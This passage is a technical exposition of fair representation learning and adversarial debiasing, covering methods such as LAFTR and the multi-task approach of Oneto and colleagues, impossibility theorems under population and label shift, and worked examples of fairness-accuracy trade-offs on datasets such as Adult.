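On Adult, Zhang and colleagues used logistic regression to predict whether income exceeded $50,000, with an adversary designed for equalized odds between the sexes. Because equalized odds concerns decisions, the adversary could sharpen the predicted probability into nearly a yes-or-no decision.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
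| False positive rate | 0.025 | 0.065 | 0.092 | 0.070 |
| False negative rate | 0.449 | 0.446 | 0.367 | 0.435 |

The equalized odds gap fell from 0.149 to 0.016, and accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. Neither of the remaining differences was statistically significant.

The false negative rates converged almost entirely because the model missed more high-earning men. Of the 3,256 men in the test set who earned more than $50,000, it identified 2,062 before debiasing and 1,840 after. Of the 590 such women, it identified 325 before and 327 after. After debiasing, it also wrongly predicted a high income for 193 more women. If people predicted to have a high income received loans, debiasing would have helped very few of the women who merited one.

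The first models Zhang and colleagues trained got stuck in poor solutions and often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. They got better results by increasing α with the square root of the number of steps while shrinking the predictor's step size, but still described the method as "often touchy" because the wrong settings could make it diverge quickly.

Fairlearn's *Adversarial Mitigation*, the guide to an open-source version of the algorithm, warns of the same problems and adds mode collapse, in which the predictor gives everyone the same prediction. With default settings on Adult, its example model predicted a low income for 98% of women and 48% of men. A tuned version reduced the parity gap to 0.13 with 80% accuracy. Fairlearn's *AdversarialFairness Fine Tuning*, a worked example with nearly the same procedure, reaches a gap of 0.03 with 81% accuracy, but by predicting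 a low income for 91% of people. Predicting a low income for everyone would be about 76% accurate and have no gap.

### An output adversary as a penalty

Madras and colleagues point out that an optimal output adversary only adds the fairness gap to the training loss. This is easy to check for demographic parity, with the adversary scored as in LAFTR. An adversary that sees only a yes-or-no decision has four possible rules. It can always answer "group 0", always answer "group 1", copy the decision or reverse it. The two constant rules score 0, and the other two score the demographic parity gap and minus the gap. The best score is therefore the gap itself, which the trainer could have calculated directly from the approval rates. The same holds for equalized odds, where the adversary uses one rule for each label.

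Zhang and colleagues score their adversary by cross-entropy, so their penalty is a different quantity. *FR-Train* (2020), which combines an output adversary with protection against corrupted data, shows that the best value such an adversary can reach is the mutual information between the prediction and the sensitive attribute. This is also a property of the predictions alone, so neither penalty constrains the predictor's internal layers or other models built on them.

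In the simulated example, the fair score is 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6, where the term in the sensitive attribute r is needed to cancel the group difference in u. If the predictor had a hidden layer holding u and r, that layer would contain the sensitive attribute even though the output satisfied demographic parity.

The two designs therefore suit different situations.

| | Shareable representation (LAFTR) | Adversarial debiasing |
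|---|---|---|
| What the trainer releases | Encoded records | One predictor, or its predictions |
| Labels needed in training | Sensitive attribute; source labels too, unless the adversary is for parity and α = 0 | Sensitive attribute and the labels of the actual task |
| What the adversary constrains | Every classifier built on Z, as far as the adversary is strong enough; for equalized odds, only errors against the source label | The predictions of one model |
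| When the task changes | The user trains an ordinary classifier on the same Z | The trainer needs new labels and trains a new predictor and adversary |

### Stability and trade-offs

If an output adversary only approximates a penalty, a trainer could use a penalty directly and avoid the difficulties of training two opposed models. In *FFB* (Fair Fairness Benchmark), Han, Chi and colleagues (2024) compared penalties on the fairness gap, penalties on the statistical dependence between prediction and group, adversarial debiasing and LAFTR, using the same data preparation for each. They ran 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets.

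The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a dependence penalty, gave the best overall balance of accuracy and fairness, although it did less well on images. For most methods, a heavier fairness weight reliably produced a smaller gap, but adversarial debiasing gave scattered results with no consistent trade-off, and changing the weight did not control them. LAFTR had the most stable fairness during training, so using an adversary does not in itself seem to cause the instability. But Han and colleagues trained and tested LAFTR on the same task, so its results are not evidence about transfer.

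One reason for caution about these results is that the benchmark did not run Zhang and colleagues' algorithm exactly. It omitted the projection and used gradient reversal, which amounts to the g − αh update, because this made training more stable. *FR-Train* dropped the projection for the same reason. So two groups found that the projection, on which the convergence argument relies, made training less stable.

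The main comparison on tabular data also divides each method's gap by the gap of an unconstrained model, and some of those gaps are tiny. For sex, the unconstrained demographic parity gap was 9.1 percentage points on the American Community Survey income task but only 0.6 on employment and 0.2 on change of address. Han and colleagues mark the last two tasks as unsuitable for studying bias. Dividing by 0.2 turns noise into large differences. But the other methods' results did not scatter in the same way under the same calculation, so the division probably explains only part of the result.

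In *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose a penalty that compares the whole distribution of predictions in the two groups, whereas a plain demographic parity penalty compares only the averages. On four tabular datasets and one image dataset, it improved demographic parity and equal opportunity over older penalties with competitive accuracy, and its trade-off between fairness and accuracy was more stable as the settings varied.

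Some recent comparisons report better results for adversarial debiasing. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, tested eight conventional fairness methods on six combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, averaging results over three random splits. Adversarial debiasing reduced the demographic parity gap in five of the six with little change in accuracy. On the Adult dataset, with sex as the sensitive attribute, the gap fell from 0.181 to 0.048. The exception was Compas, a dataset of criminal defendants, where the gap between the sexes rose from 0.284 to 0.348.

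The equal opportunity gap on Adult instead rose from 0.096 to 0.218, the largest gap among the eight methods. Li and colleagues used IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit, whose adversary receives the true label, which is the set-up for equalized odds. The increase therefore looks like the drift towards demographic parity that Zhang and colleagues had to correct by hand. Anyone training a model for equalized odds should measure it rather than assume that giving the adversary the label ensures it.

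In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) used a wider range of data, testing seven methods and an unconstrained baseline on 136 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, with five random seeds each. Adversarial debiasing, grid search and the prototype method of Zemel and colleagues tended to rank well, but their rankings varied greatly between combinations. Adversarial debiasing often lost a lot of accuracy in exchange for fairness. The prototype method sometimes failed because it did not converge or gave everyone the same label. For most methods, an important predictor of success was how easily the sensitive attribute could be inferred from the other columns. The success of adversarial debiasing depended less on this and more on details such as the share of yes-or-no columns, which gives practitioners little to go on when deciding whether to use it.

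When adversarial debiasing works, a method that takes less computation may do as well. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) adjusts the predictions of an existing model and compares this approach with adversarial debiasing on Adult, Compas and a German credit dataset. Both methods brought the ratio of the groups' positive prediction rates to within 5% of equality on all three datasets, with nearly the same accuracy.

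## Learning one representation from many source tasks

LAFTR learns from at most one source task, and its theorem covers only people from the same population. Some data owners have labels for many related tasks, each with its own population. An education authority, for example, might hold exam results from 139 schools and want a representation that a 140th can use. In *Learning Fair and Transferable Representations*, Oneto, Donini and colleagues (2020) proposed a method for this situation that needs no adversary. The method gives the two groups the same average representation on every source task, and a theorem limits how far the averages can differ on new tasks.

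One of the datasets contains records of 15,362 London students at 139 schools from 1985 to 1987. Each school is a task, which is to predict a student's exam score from 22 inputs, such as ethnic group and the share of students at the school who are eligible for free meals. The sensitive attribute is gender.

### One matrix for every task

A linear predictor multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Separate predictors for the 139 schools would have 22 weights each, or 3,058 in total, and each school has only about 110 students to learn from. Oneto and colleagues instead write the weights for task t as wₜ = Abₜ. All tasks share the matrix A, which has a row for each input and a column for each of r factors. Each task has its own list bₜ of r numbers. With three factors, A would hold 66 numbers and the 139 lists would hold 417 in total. A student's representation is Aᵀx, a list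 of r weighted sums of the student's inputs x.

Let cₜ be the average input in one group minus the average input in the other, within task t. The method solves this problem:

minimise (1/Tm) Σₜ Σᵢ (yₜᵢ − bₜ·Aᵀxₜᵢ)² + (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)

subject to Aᵀcₜ = 0 for every task t

Here T is the number of tasks, m the number of people in each, y the label and B the table of all the bₜ. ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A. The penalty on the size of A and B, with strength λ, favours solutions that rely mostly on a few factors.

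The constraint makes the groups' average representations equal, so any linear predictor built on the representation has the same average output for both groups. Equal average probabilities have the same effect in the prototype method. Suppose the inputs are an earlier test score and attendance, and girls at some school average one point more than boys on both, so c = (1, 1). A column (1, −1) of A satisfies the constraint because 1 − 1 = 0, but (1, 0) does not. The representation can then contain the difference between test score and attendance, but not the test score alone. Oneto and colleagues call equal averages a "crude approximation" to demographic parity and chose them because they give a simple linear condition on A.

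They solve the problem by alternating between its two unknowns:

1. Keep A fixed and find each bₜ. This is a separate ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) for every task.
2. Keep every bₜ fixed and find A, which is one large least-squares problem with the fairness constraints.
3. Repeat both steps until the solution settles.

For a new task, the user takes A as it is and fits an ordinary ridge regression to Aᵀx, with no fairness constraint.

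Each extra task makes the constraint harder to satisfy, because every column of A must be at right angles to every cₜ. With two inputs, two tasks with differences (1, 0) and (0, 1) leave only A = 0, which gives everyone the same prediction. Something similar is likely with 139 schools and 22 inputs. Even if boys and girls were alike, the averages of 55 boys and 55 girls would typically differ by about 0.2 standard deviations on any input, and the direction of the difference would vary from school to school. (A single-sex school has no cₜ.) When the constraint is too strict, Oneto and colleagues suggest requiring only that the average of ‖Aᵀcₜ‖² over the source tasks stay below some tolerance, or adding that average to the objective as a penalty.

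### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the source tasks are independent random draws from one distribution of tasks, and it covers new tasks from that distribution, so the 140th school has to come from the same pool as the other 139. Within each task, the people are also independent draws. Every input vector x has length 1, every label lies between −1 and 1, and the owner rescales A so that ‖A‖ = 1.

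The method also relies on the tasks sharing a few factors, but only for accuracy. One half of the theorem bounds the average error on new tasks by the average error on the source tasks plus a margin. If the tasks have little in common, no small set of factors predicts well, so the source error stays high and the bound permits a high error on new tasks too. The margin shrinks with more tasks, but part of it depends only on m, because the user of a new task still has to learn that task's b from m people.

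The other half concerns fairness. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the source data,

average of ‖Aᵀc‖² on new tasks ≤ average of ‖Aᵀcₜ‖² on the source tasks + 96L/T + 6√(sL/T)

where L = ln(8r²/δ), and r is now the smaller of the number of inputs and the number of tasks. The quantity s measures how much the groups differ in the raw data. It is the average squared difference between the groups' means in the direction where that average is largest. If the constraint holds exactly, the source average is zero and the last two terms limit the unfairness on new tasks by themselves.

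The published statement refers to the matrix learned without the fairness constraint, but the proof holds for every A with ‖A‖ = 1 because it compares the observed group differences with those expected on new tasks.

### How large the bound is

For the school data, r = 22 and T = 139, the number of schools. With 95% confidence, δ = 0.05 and L = ln(77,440) ≈ 11.3, so 96L/T is about 7.8. But ‖Aᵀc‖² can never exceed 4, because inputs of length 1 have group averages of length at most 1, and two such averages differ by at most 2. With 139 schools, the theorem's guarantee is therefore true of any representation.

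| Source tasks | 96L/T | 6√(sL/T), if s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 139 | 7.8 | 0.17 |
| 271 | 4.0 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.06 |
| 10,800 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The 96L/T term drops just below 4 at 271 tasks and reaches 0.1 at roughly 10,800. Even 0.1 is a weak guarantee, because the groups' average representations could still differ by about √0.1 ≈ 0.32. A predictor whose weights have length 1 could then give the groups average predictions that differ by the same amount, on a scale from −1 to 1.

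Most of the looseness comes from the constant. The proof's general inequality about random matrices contributes a factor of 24, and the largest possible squared difference contributes the 4. An owner could get a smaller figure by learning A from 100 schools and measuring ‖Aᵀc‖² on the other 39. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, then gives a margin of about 0.78 at the same confidence, which is still large but informative.

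The formula is more useful as a guide to what helps. Doubling the number of source tasks halves the 96L/T term and cuts the 6√(sL/T) term by about 30%. The number of inputs matters little because it appears only inside a logarithm. Going from 22 inputs to 220 raises L from 11.3 to 15.9, provided there are at least 220 tasks. The number of people per task does not appear in the formula, so more students per school cannot replace more schools. If the groups already look alike in the raw data, s is small and the 6√(sL/T) term nearly vanishes.

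The result is also an average over new tasks, so a particular school could be much worse than the average. Since ‖Aᵀc‖² is never negative, at most one new school in ten can have a value ten or more times the average.

### Equal means and unequal decisions

Equal means rule out some unfairness. *LEACE* (2023), which gives a formula for removing a concept from a model's internal features, proves that groups have equal means exactly when no linear predictor of the group can beat a constant guess under cross-entropy or any other convex loss. But, as Louizos and colleagues pointed out for the prototype method, equal means do not imply equal approval rates once a bank applies a threshold.

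For example, a representation could have a single feature that is always 0 in one group and is +1 or −1 equally often in the other. Both means are 0, so the constraint holds. But a user who approves people whose feature has an absolute value above 0.5 approves nobody in the first group and everybody in the second. Even the simpler rule of approving people whose feature is above 0.5 gives a demographic parity gap of 0.5.

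Oneto, Donini and colleagues show in *Learning Fair and Transferable Representations with Theoretical Guarantees*, a later version of the paper, that a linear score with a threshold at zero can do worse than that. In one instance of their example, 90% of the first group score 0.11 and 10% score −1, while the second group has the same scores with the signs reversed. Both groups average about zero, but a rule that approves positive scores approves 90% of the first group and 10% of the second.

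They also give a test for such cases. For each group, it computes the absolute difference between the average score and the average after every score is replaced with +1 or −1 according to its sign. Half the sum of the two differences, plus the gap in average scores, is an upper limit on the gap in approval rates. In the example, the limit and the gap are both 0.8. Oneto and colleagues report that the half-sum has usually been below 0.05 on real data, so extreme cases may be rare. But the test requires a finished predictor and each person's group, so an owner cannot run it for a user whose task doesn't exist yet.

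Matching means is again a common way to clean the features of large pretrained models before sharing them. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that nonlinear models may still recover the attribute afterwards, and that the means match only on the data the owner used to fit the correction. On new people, the remaining squared difference between the means grows with the number of features and shrinks as the fitting sample gets larger.

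### Matching more than the mean

A 2020 follow-up by Oneto, Donini and colleagues, *Exploiting MMD and Sinkhorn Divergences for Fair and Transferable Representation Learning*, replaces the constraint with penalties that compare whole distributions. It also allows a nonlinear representation by replacing A with one neural network layer. Each task keeps its own linear predictor on top, and training minimises prediction error plus γ times the distance between the groups' representations, averaged over the source tasks.

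One of the distances is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Louizos and colleagues had used for a single task. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two points are. The squared MMD is the average similarity within one group, plus the average similarity within the other, minus twice the average similarity between members of different groups. In the example with values 0 and ±1, a Gaussian kernel, exp(−(a − b)²/2), gives 1 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.61 ≈ 0.35, so the penalty detects the difference. If the kernel is instead the product of the two points, every term is zero, because that kernel compares only the groups' means.

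The Sinkhorn divergence instead measures the smallest average squared distance needed to move one group's points onto the other's. A smoothing term makes this easier to compute. In the same example, every point has to move a distance of 1, so the divergence without smoothing is 1.

For MMD, Oneto and colleagues prove that the average squared discrepancy on new tasks exceeds the source average by at most order √(r/T), where r is the size of the representation. They describe the constants only as small, so the value of this bound, unlike the earlier one, cannot be computed. They have no such theorem for the Sinkhorn divergence, because a proof would require knowing the bias of its estimate and how sensitive that estimate is to changes in the data.

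They compare √(r/T) with √(r/n), the order of the bound for learning a fair representation from scratch on a new task with n people per group. Sharing helps when there are more tasks than people per group, which is only modestly true of the schools (139 tasks and about 55 students of each sex). Their university data consist of ten exams and 5,000 students, so there the comparison favours learning from scratch. If the same students sit all ten exams, the tasks are also not independent draws of populations, and parity would carry over from one exam to another simply because the people are the same, as in LAFTR's theorem.

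A small MMD is also a weaker guarantee than a low score for the best possible adversary. Suppose everyone in one group has the value 0.01 and everyone in the other has −0.01. With the Gaussian kernel the squared MMD is only 0.0004, but the best adversary would score 1, and a user who approves positive values would approve all of one group and none of the other. Oneto and colleagues prove that the MMD of the representation limits the MMD of a linear predictor's output if the weights are bounded and the kernels suitable, but this does not limit the gap between the groups after the output is thresholded.

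MMD and the Sinkhorn divergence added little to matching means. When trained on all the schools but one and tested on the one left out, the linear method had a parity gap of 0.088 with no fairness term, 0.022 with equal means, 0.020 with MMD and 0.017 with the Sinkhorn divergence. The three fair versions had nearly the same error. Most of the disparity in this dataset was apparently a difference in averages. With a nonlinear layer on the university data, all three reduced the gap much less on a new exam, from 0.175 to between 0.115 and 0.136.

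### Objections from the reviewers

NeurIPS 2020 published the follow-up and its reviews. One reviewer objected that the theorem leaves out changes in P(Y | X, S), the way the label depends on the inputs and the sensitive attribute. Demographic parity ignores labels, so such changes cannot make the representation less fair, but they can make it useless. For example, if attendance predicts nothing at the first 139 schools, the method may drop it, and predictions would then be poor at a school where attendance matters. The reviewer therefore described the theorem as a result about changes in the mix of people, and after reading the authors' reply still considered the lack of any theory about accuracy on new tasks "a large hole".

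The objection is fair for the follow-up but less so for the linear method, because the accuracy half of the earlier theorem allows the relation between inputs and labels to vary from task to task, as long as the same few factors remain useful. NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020) accepting the follow-up suggested extending its theory to accuracy in future work and said the paper should clarify which changes its result covers.

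Another reviewer doubted that practitioners would rely on demographic parity alone and called the setting with many tasks "fictitious", but some real cases resemble it. A health service could learn a representation from some of its hospitals by predicting which emergency patients need admission, then share it with the rest. The hospitals might reasonably count as draws from one distribution. A data owner who does not know what users will predict can rarely assume that the users' tasks come from the same distribution as the source tasks. For example, if an insurer buys the school records to predict accident claims, its task does not come from the same distribution as the schools' tasks.

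## What the source and target data must have in common

An insurer that buys a school authority's representations to predict accident claims has a different label, probably different people, and perhaps a different idea of whom to protect. The groups will still be treated alike, and the predictions will still be useful, only if four assumptions hold:

1. **Same population.** Within each group, the representation has the same distribution in the target data as in the source data. Every fairness metric needs this.
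2. **Same groups.** The sensitive attribute divides people in the same way, and the user adds no other data about them. Every metric needs this too.
3. **Matching labels.** The labels that trained the encoder agree with the target labels. Equalized odds needs this, but demographic parity does not.
4. **Relevant information.** The representation still holds whatever predicts the target label. Accuracy depends on this.

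### The same population

If the representation Z is independent of the sensitive attribute A, every classifier built on Z approves the same share of each group, whatever the target label. The LAFTR theorem covers representations that are only nearly independent of A. But equal shares are guaranteed only in the population where Z is independent of A.

Suppose a credit bureau reduces each record to one bit, which is 1 if the person earns more than the median for their own group. The bit is 1 for half of each group, so a bank that approves those people has a demographic parity gap of zero. The bank then opens a branch in a district where group 0 is unusually well paid. Of the branch's applicants, 80% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 earn more than the bureau's median for their group. The gap at this branch is 0.30, although the encoder and the bank's rule are unchanged.

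Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, prove that this can happen to any useful encoder. Take any set of possible people, divided into two non-empty groups, and any representation that does not give everyone the same value. Then some population drawn from those people, and some classifier built on the representation, have a demographic parity gap above 0.9. The proof constructs the population:

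1. Pick a classifier that approves some people and refuses others.
2. Find an approved person in one group and a refused person in the other. Such a pair always exists. If the classifier treats everyone in one group alike, somebody in the other group gets the opposite decision. If it does not, anyone in the other group can be paired with a person who got the opposite decision.
3. Let half the population be people like the first and half be people like the second. One group then gets every approval and the other gets none.

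Lechner and colleagues call the search for a representation that is fair for all tasks "basically a futile effort". Their theorem supports a narrower claim, that no guarantee can cover every possible population. In a revised version of the paper, *Inherent Limitations of Multi-Task Fair Representations*, Lechner and Ben-David (2022) acknowledge that a real applicant pool is unlikely to resemble the one in the proof. They add that any shift in who applies is still likely to affect fairness, and they ask that claims about fair representations specify the populations they cover.

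The theorem also assumes that the encoder always gives the same record the same value, so it does not cover encoders that add random noise. If the bureau reports each person's bit correctly with probability 0.6 and flips it otherwise, no user can produce a gap above 0.2 in any population, because even two groups with opposite bits would have rates of 0.6 and 0.4. However, the reported bit is then wrong 40% of the time.

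For ordinary encoders, the useful question is how far the target population has moved. Let d be the largest gap that any classifier could produce on the source data. Let d₀ and d₁ be the largest changes, between source and target, in the share of group 0 and of group 1 that any one classifier approves. Then

target gap ≤ d₀ + d + d₁

because group 0's approval rate has moved by at most d₀ and group 1's by at most d₁. At the new branch the limit is 0.30 + 0 + 0, which is exactly the gap. The limit is pessimistic when both groups move together. If 80% of each group's applicants had the bit, the gap would be zero but the limit would be 0.60.

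This calculation needs no target labels, so an owner could estimate all three numbers from a sample of the bank's applicants and their groups. The shift in Z can also be no larger than the shift in the raw records, because processing data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) uses this standard result for another purpose.

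A change in the relative sizes of the groups does not by itself affect the gap, because the gap is the difference between rates computed within each group. Lechner and colleagues give the example of a training set with 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch with 80 and 37 applicants. With so few applicants, though, the observed gap varies by chance. If the branch approves half of each group on average, the standard deviation of the observed gap is about 0.10.

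The confidence level in methods like Luo and colleagues' does not cover a different pool of applicants. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023), which describes an earlier version of their method, nevertheless argues that an owner with a fair representation can release it to anyone "without concern".

Lechner and Ben-David find it hard to think of realistic cases where the assumption holds. Applicants to a university programme differ between universities and from year to year, and loan applicants differ by branch, date and amount requested. They also note that Zemel and colleagues defined parity for "a random element" of each group without specifying the pool it is drawn from, which could be the applicants for one post or a whole city. The assumption is least plausible when people choose whether to apply, and most plausible when the user decides about the same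 people whose records the owner encoded, as when the bank in the advertising example chose a credit card to show each visitor.

### The same groups, and nothing added

A representation that hides which group people belong to under one grouping may still reveal their group under another. Groupings can differ even for the same data. Madras and colleagues split the Heritage Health patients at age 70, while Pouget and colleagues split them at 60.

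| Age | Patients | Patients with Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 100 | 40 |
| 60 to 69 | 50 | 35 |
| 70 and over | 50 | 25 |

If the age groups are split at 70, half of each group has Z = 1, so Z is independent of age group and no classifier built on it has a parity gap. If they are split at 60, 40% of one group and 60% of the other have Z = 1, and a user can build a classifier with a gap of 0.20.

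Protecting two attributes separately does not protect their combinations. If a bit is 1 for older men and younger women and 0 for everyone else, and the four combinations are equally common, then the bit is 1 for half of each sex and half of each age band. A user who approves everyone whose bit is 1 approves every older man and no older woman.

The user must also have no other data to combine with Z. In the earlier example, two datasets that were each harmless revealed everyone's group when joined. Lechner and Ben-David similarly prove that two features can each prevent a user from violating equalized odds when used alone, but allow the largest possible gap when used together.

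Lechner and Ben-David prove that adding any feature from a broad class can make the classifier chosen by a user who only wants accuracy either fairer or less fair, depending on the other columns. This can happen even when the feature is unrelated to both the group and the label. An owner therefore cannot vet columns one at a time, and a guarantee for Z no longer holds once a bank adds its own transaction records.

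### Labels that match the metric

Equalized odds depends on the true labels, so a representation that satisfies it on the source task can violate it on a new task, even for the same people. Suppose the owner's representation Z is the source label, whose base rates are 0.6 in group 0 and 0.3 in group 1. Z is then the same for everyone with the same source label, so an adversary that already has that label learns nothing more about the group from Z. Every classifier built on Z has an equalized odds gap of zero on the source task.

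Now a user wants to predict a target label with base rates of 0.9 and 0.2 that is unrelated to Z within each group. With 100 people in each group, the counts are:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Target label 1 | 90 | 20 |
| Target label 1, and Z = 1 | 54 | 6 |
| Target label 0 | 10 | 80 |
| Target label 0, and Z = 1 | 6 | 24 |

Of the 90 people with Z = 1, 60 have target label 1, compared with only 50 of the 110 with Z = 0. The most accurate classifier therefore predicts 1 when Z = 1 and 0 when Z = 0. Its false positive rates are 6/10 = 0.6 and 24/80 = 0.3, and its false negative rates are 36/90 = 0.4 and 14/20 = 0.7, so the equalized odds gap is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

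This user does not intend to discriminate. The classifier is correct for 60% of people, compared with 55% for always predicting 1. The whole improvement comes from using Z to infer group membership, because within each group Z carries no information about the target label.

Switching to demographic parity does not guarantee equalized odds. In the admissions example of Zemel and colleagues, economics grades predict success in one community and sport predicts it in another. Suppose half of each group excels at economics and the other half at sport, and Z records which. Z is then independent of the group. If the economists succeed in group 0 and the athletes succeed in group 1, and group 0 makes up 60% of applicants, the most accurate rule using Z admits the economists. It classifies everyone in group 0 correctly and everyone in group 1 incorrectly. The parity gap is zero, but the equalized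 odds gap is 2, the largest possible.

Zhao and Gordon show that the difference between the groups' error rates is at most the sum of three terms: the unpredictable noise in the labels, the distance between the groups' distributions, and the disagreement between the best prediction rules for the two groups. A parity encoder reduces only the distance, and in the admissions example the best rules disagree about every applicant.

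### Two tasks at once

Could a cleverer encoder satisfy equalized odds for two tasks? Lechner and colleagues prove that it generally cannot if it is also to be useful for both. Their main theorem concerns two tasks for the same population, where at least one has different base rates in the two groups. No representation can meet all three of these conditions:

- Every classifier built on it satisfies equalized odds for the first task.
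- Every classifier built on it satisfies equalized odds for the second task.
- It allows a perfect classifier for each task.

The proof applies equalized odds to both perfect classifiers. Suppose the tasks are to predict who repays a loan and who has a car accident. The perfect accident classifier must satisfy equalized odds for repayment, so repayers have accidents at the same rate in both groups, and so do defaulters. The perfect repayment classifier must satisfy equalized odds for accidents, so the share of repayers among people who have accidents is also the same in both groups. Together, these shares determine the base rates. For example, if 20% of repayers and 40% of defaulters have accidents, and half of the people with accidents repay, then two-thirds of each group must be repayers. Both groups must therefore have the same base rates for both tasks, which contradicts the premise.

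The 2021 statement excludes only identical labels. Lechner and Ben-David's revision also excludes exact opposites, such as repayment and default. This exclusion is needed because a representation equal to the repayment label satisfies equalized odds for predicting either one and allows a perfect classifier for both.

They also prove an equalized odds version of the result about populations. For any fixed labelling rule, and any representation that allows a non-constant classifier other than the rule itself or its opposite, some population gives an equalized odds gap of at least 1 out of 2. (They halve the sum of the two differences, so their own figure is 0.5.)

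The two-task theorem requires perfect classifiers and fairness from every possible classifier. Lechner and colleagues leave for future work a version that relates unfairness to task similarity, but a rough limit is easy to derive. This example keeps the source base rates of 0.6 and 0.3 and the source gap of zero, and assumes that the target label differs from the source label for 3% of each group. Positive labels cover 60% of group 0, so relabelling 3% of the group can change the distribution of Z among its positives by at most 0.03/0.6 = 0.05. The same calculation gives 0.10 for the positives in group 1, and 0.075 and 0.043 for the negatives in the two groups. The target gap is at most the sum of these four limits, about 0.27. A 3% disagreement between labels can therefore account for most of the gap an owner would tolerate, and an owner who has never seen the target labels cannot know that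 the disagreement is only 3%.

A representation cannot guarantee some fairness metrics even for one task. Predictive rate parity requires that, among people who get the same decision, the share with a positive true label is equal in both groups. Whatever the representation, a user can approve everyone, and the share in each group is then its base rate. Lechner and colleagues conclude that no representation can guarantee this metric for every classifier unless the base rates are equal.

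*Fair Representation* (2021), by Shen and colleagues, gives a partial answer. It shows that seven group fairness metrics on unknown tasks have limits that depend on how nearly independent the representation is of the group and how well it predicts the label (how "discriminative" it is). These limits grow in proportion to the shortfalls in the two properties. The guarantee covers only tasks for which the representation is discriminative, so it does not cover the target task in the counterexample, where Z barely helps prediction.

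In the ideal case, Z has the same distribution in both groups and fully determines the label. Z and the label together are then independent of the group, so every classifier that uses Z satisfies all the metrics. The label itself is also independent of the group, so this case requires equal base rates, as Shen and colleagues prove. With unequal base rates, the guarantees are approximate, and an owner who wants to state them needs some idea of how well Z will predict labels that nobody has yet collected.

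### Information the target task needs

An encoder may discard information that a later task needs, such as the transport planner's commuting distances. What can an owner promise a user about accuracy without the target labels?

McNamara and colleagues use the reconstruction error, which is the average distance between a person's original record and the cleaned record the encoder produces. Both records have the same columns, so a user can apply the same rule to either. Their theorem uses this error to bound the extra loss on any target task, provided that the rule is smooth, meaning that it gives similar records similar probabilities. Suppose income is the only column, and a rule changes a person's probability of approval by at most 0.02 for each $1,000 of income. If the encoder moves each reported income by $3,000 on average, the average error in the approval probabilities grows by at most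 0.06.

The theorem does not cover a rule with a sharp cut-off, such as approving everyone who earns above $50,000, because a tiny change in income can reverse the decision. The limit can also be very loose for a particular task, such as predicting repayment, because the reconstruction error includes any distortion of columns that are irrelevant to that task.

The theorem concerns a rule that would have worked on the original records. Reusing a representation to learn a good rule with fewer labels requires further conditions. McNamara (2019), in *Learning Provably Useful Representations, with Applications to Fairness*, studies this for representations in general and finds that these conditions depend on structure that the source and target distributions share. The shared factors in the work of Oneto and colleagues are one example.

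### The price of parity when base rates differ

Even when all four assumptions hold, demographic parity costs accuracy if the target label is more common in one group. Zhao and Gordon derive the minimum cost in three steps:

1. In a group with base rate r, a classifier that gives positive predictions to a share p is wrong about at least |r − p| of the group.
2. The difference between the base rates, |r₀ − r₁|, is at most |r₀ − p₀| + |p₀ − p₁| + |p₁ − r₁|. The middle term is the demographic parity gap, and the other two are at most the groups' error rates.
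3. Rearranging gives: error rate in group 0 + error rate in group 1 ≥ base-rate difference − parity gap.

With base rates of 0.30 and 0.10 and exact parity, the error rates sum to at least 0.20. The choice of how many people to approve only moves the errors between the groups:

| Share approved in both groups | Least error, group 0 | Least error, group 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
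| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The bound weights the groups equally, whatever their sizes, but overall accuracy gives more weight to the larger group. If group 0 is much larger, a user who wants the highest overall accuracy will approve 30% of each group and make all the unavoidable errors in group 1.

For a representation, the best adversary's score can replace the parity gap, so the limit on accuracy applies to every task. If the best adversary scores 0.05 and some future label has base rates of 0.9 and 0.2 in the two groups, the groups' error rates will sum to at least 0.65. The owner accepts this loss of accuracy for users without knowing their tasks.

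Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off on Adult, where the base rates are 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women, a difference of 0.197. They trained a neural network to predict income, along with an adversary trained to infer sex from the network's last hidden layer, and varied the adversary's weight. The last column below is the theoretical minimum, 0.197 minus the gap.

| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Sum of the two error rates | Parity gap | Minimum possible sum |
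|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

The measured errors rose as the gap fell, as the theory predicts, but they stayed well above the theoretical minimum. Adding an adversary with a weight of 5 shrank the gap by 0.157 and raised the sum of the errors by only 0.020. The network without an adversary already made many mistakes, so it could approach parity largely by making different ones. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 removed almost none of the remaining gap and added another 0.065 to the sum of the errors, which looks more like a result of over-training against the adversary than an unavoidable increase. The minimum would matter more for a very accurate predictor.

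Two other papers try to find the best achievable trade-off, so that researchers can compare a method with it and not only with other methods. *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* (2021) calculates it exactly, but only for encoders from a restricted mathematical family. *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (2024) estimates it numerically and uses the estimates to score existing representations on face images and census data.

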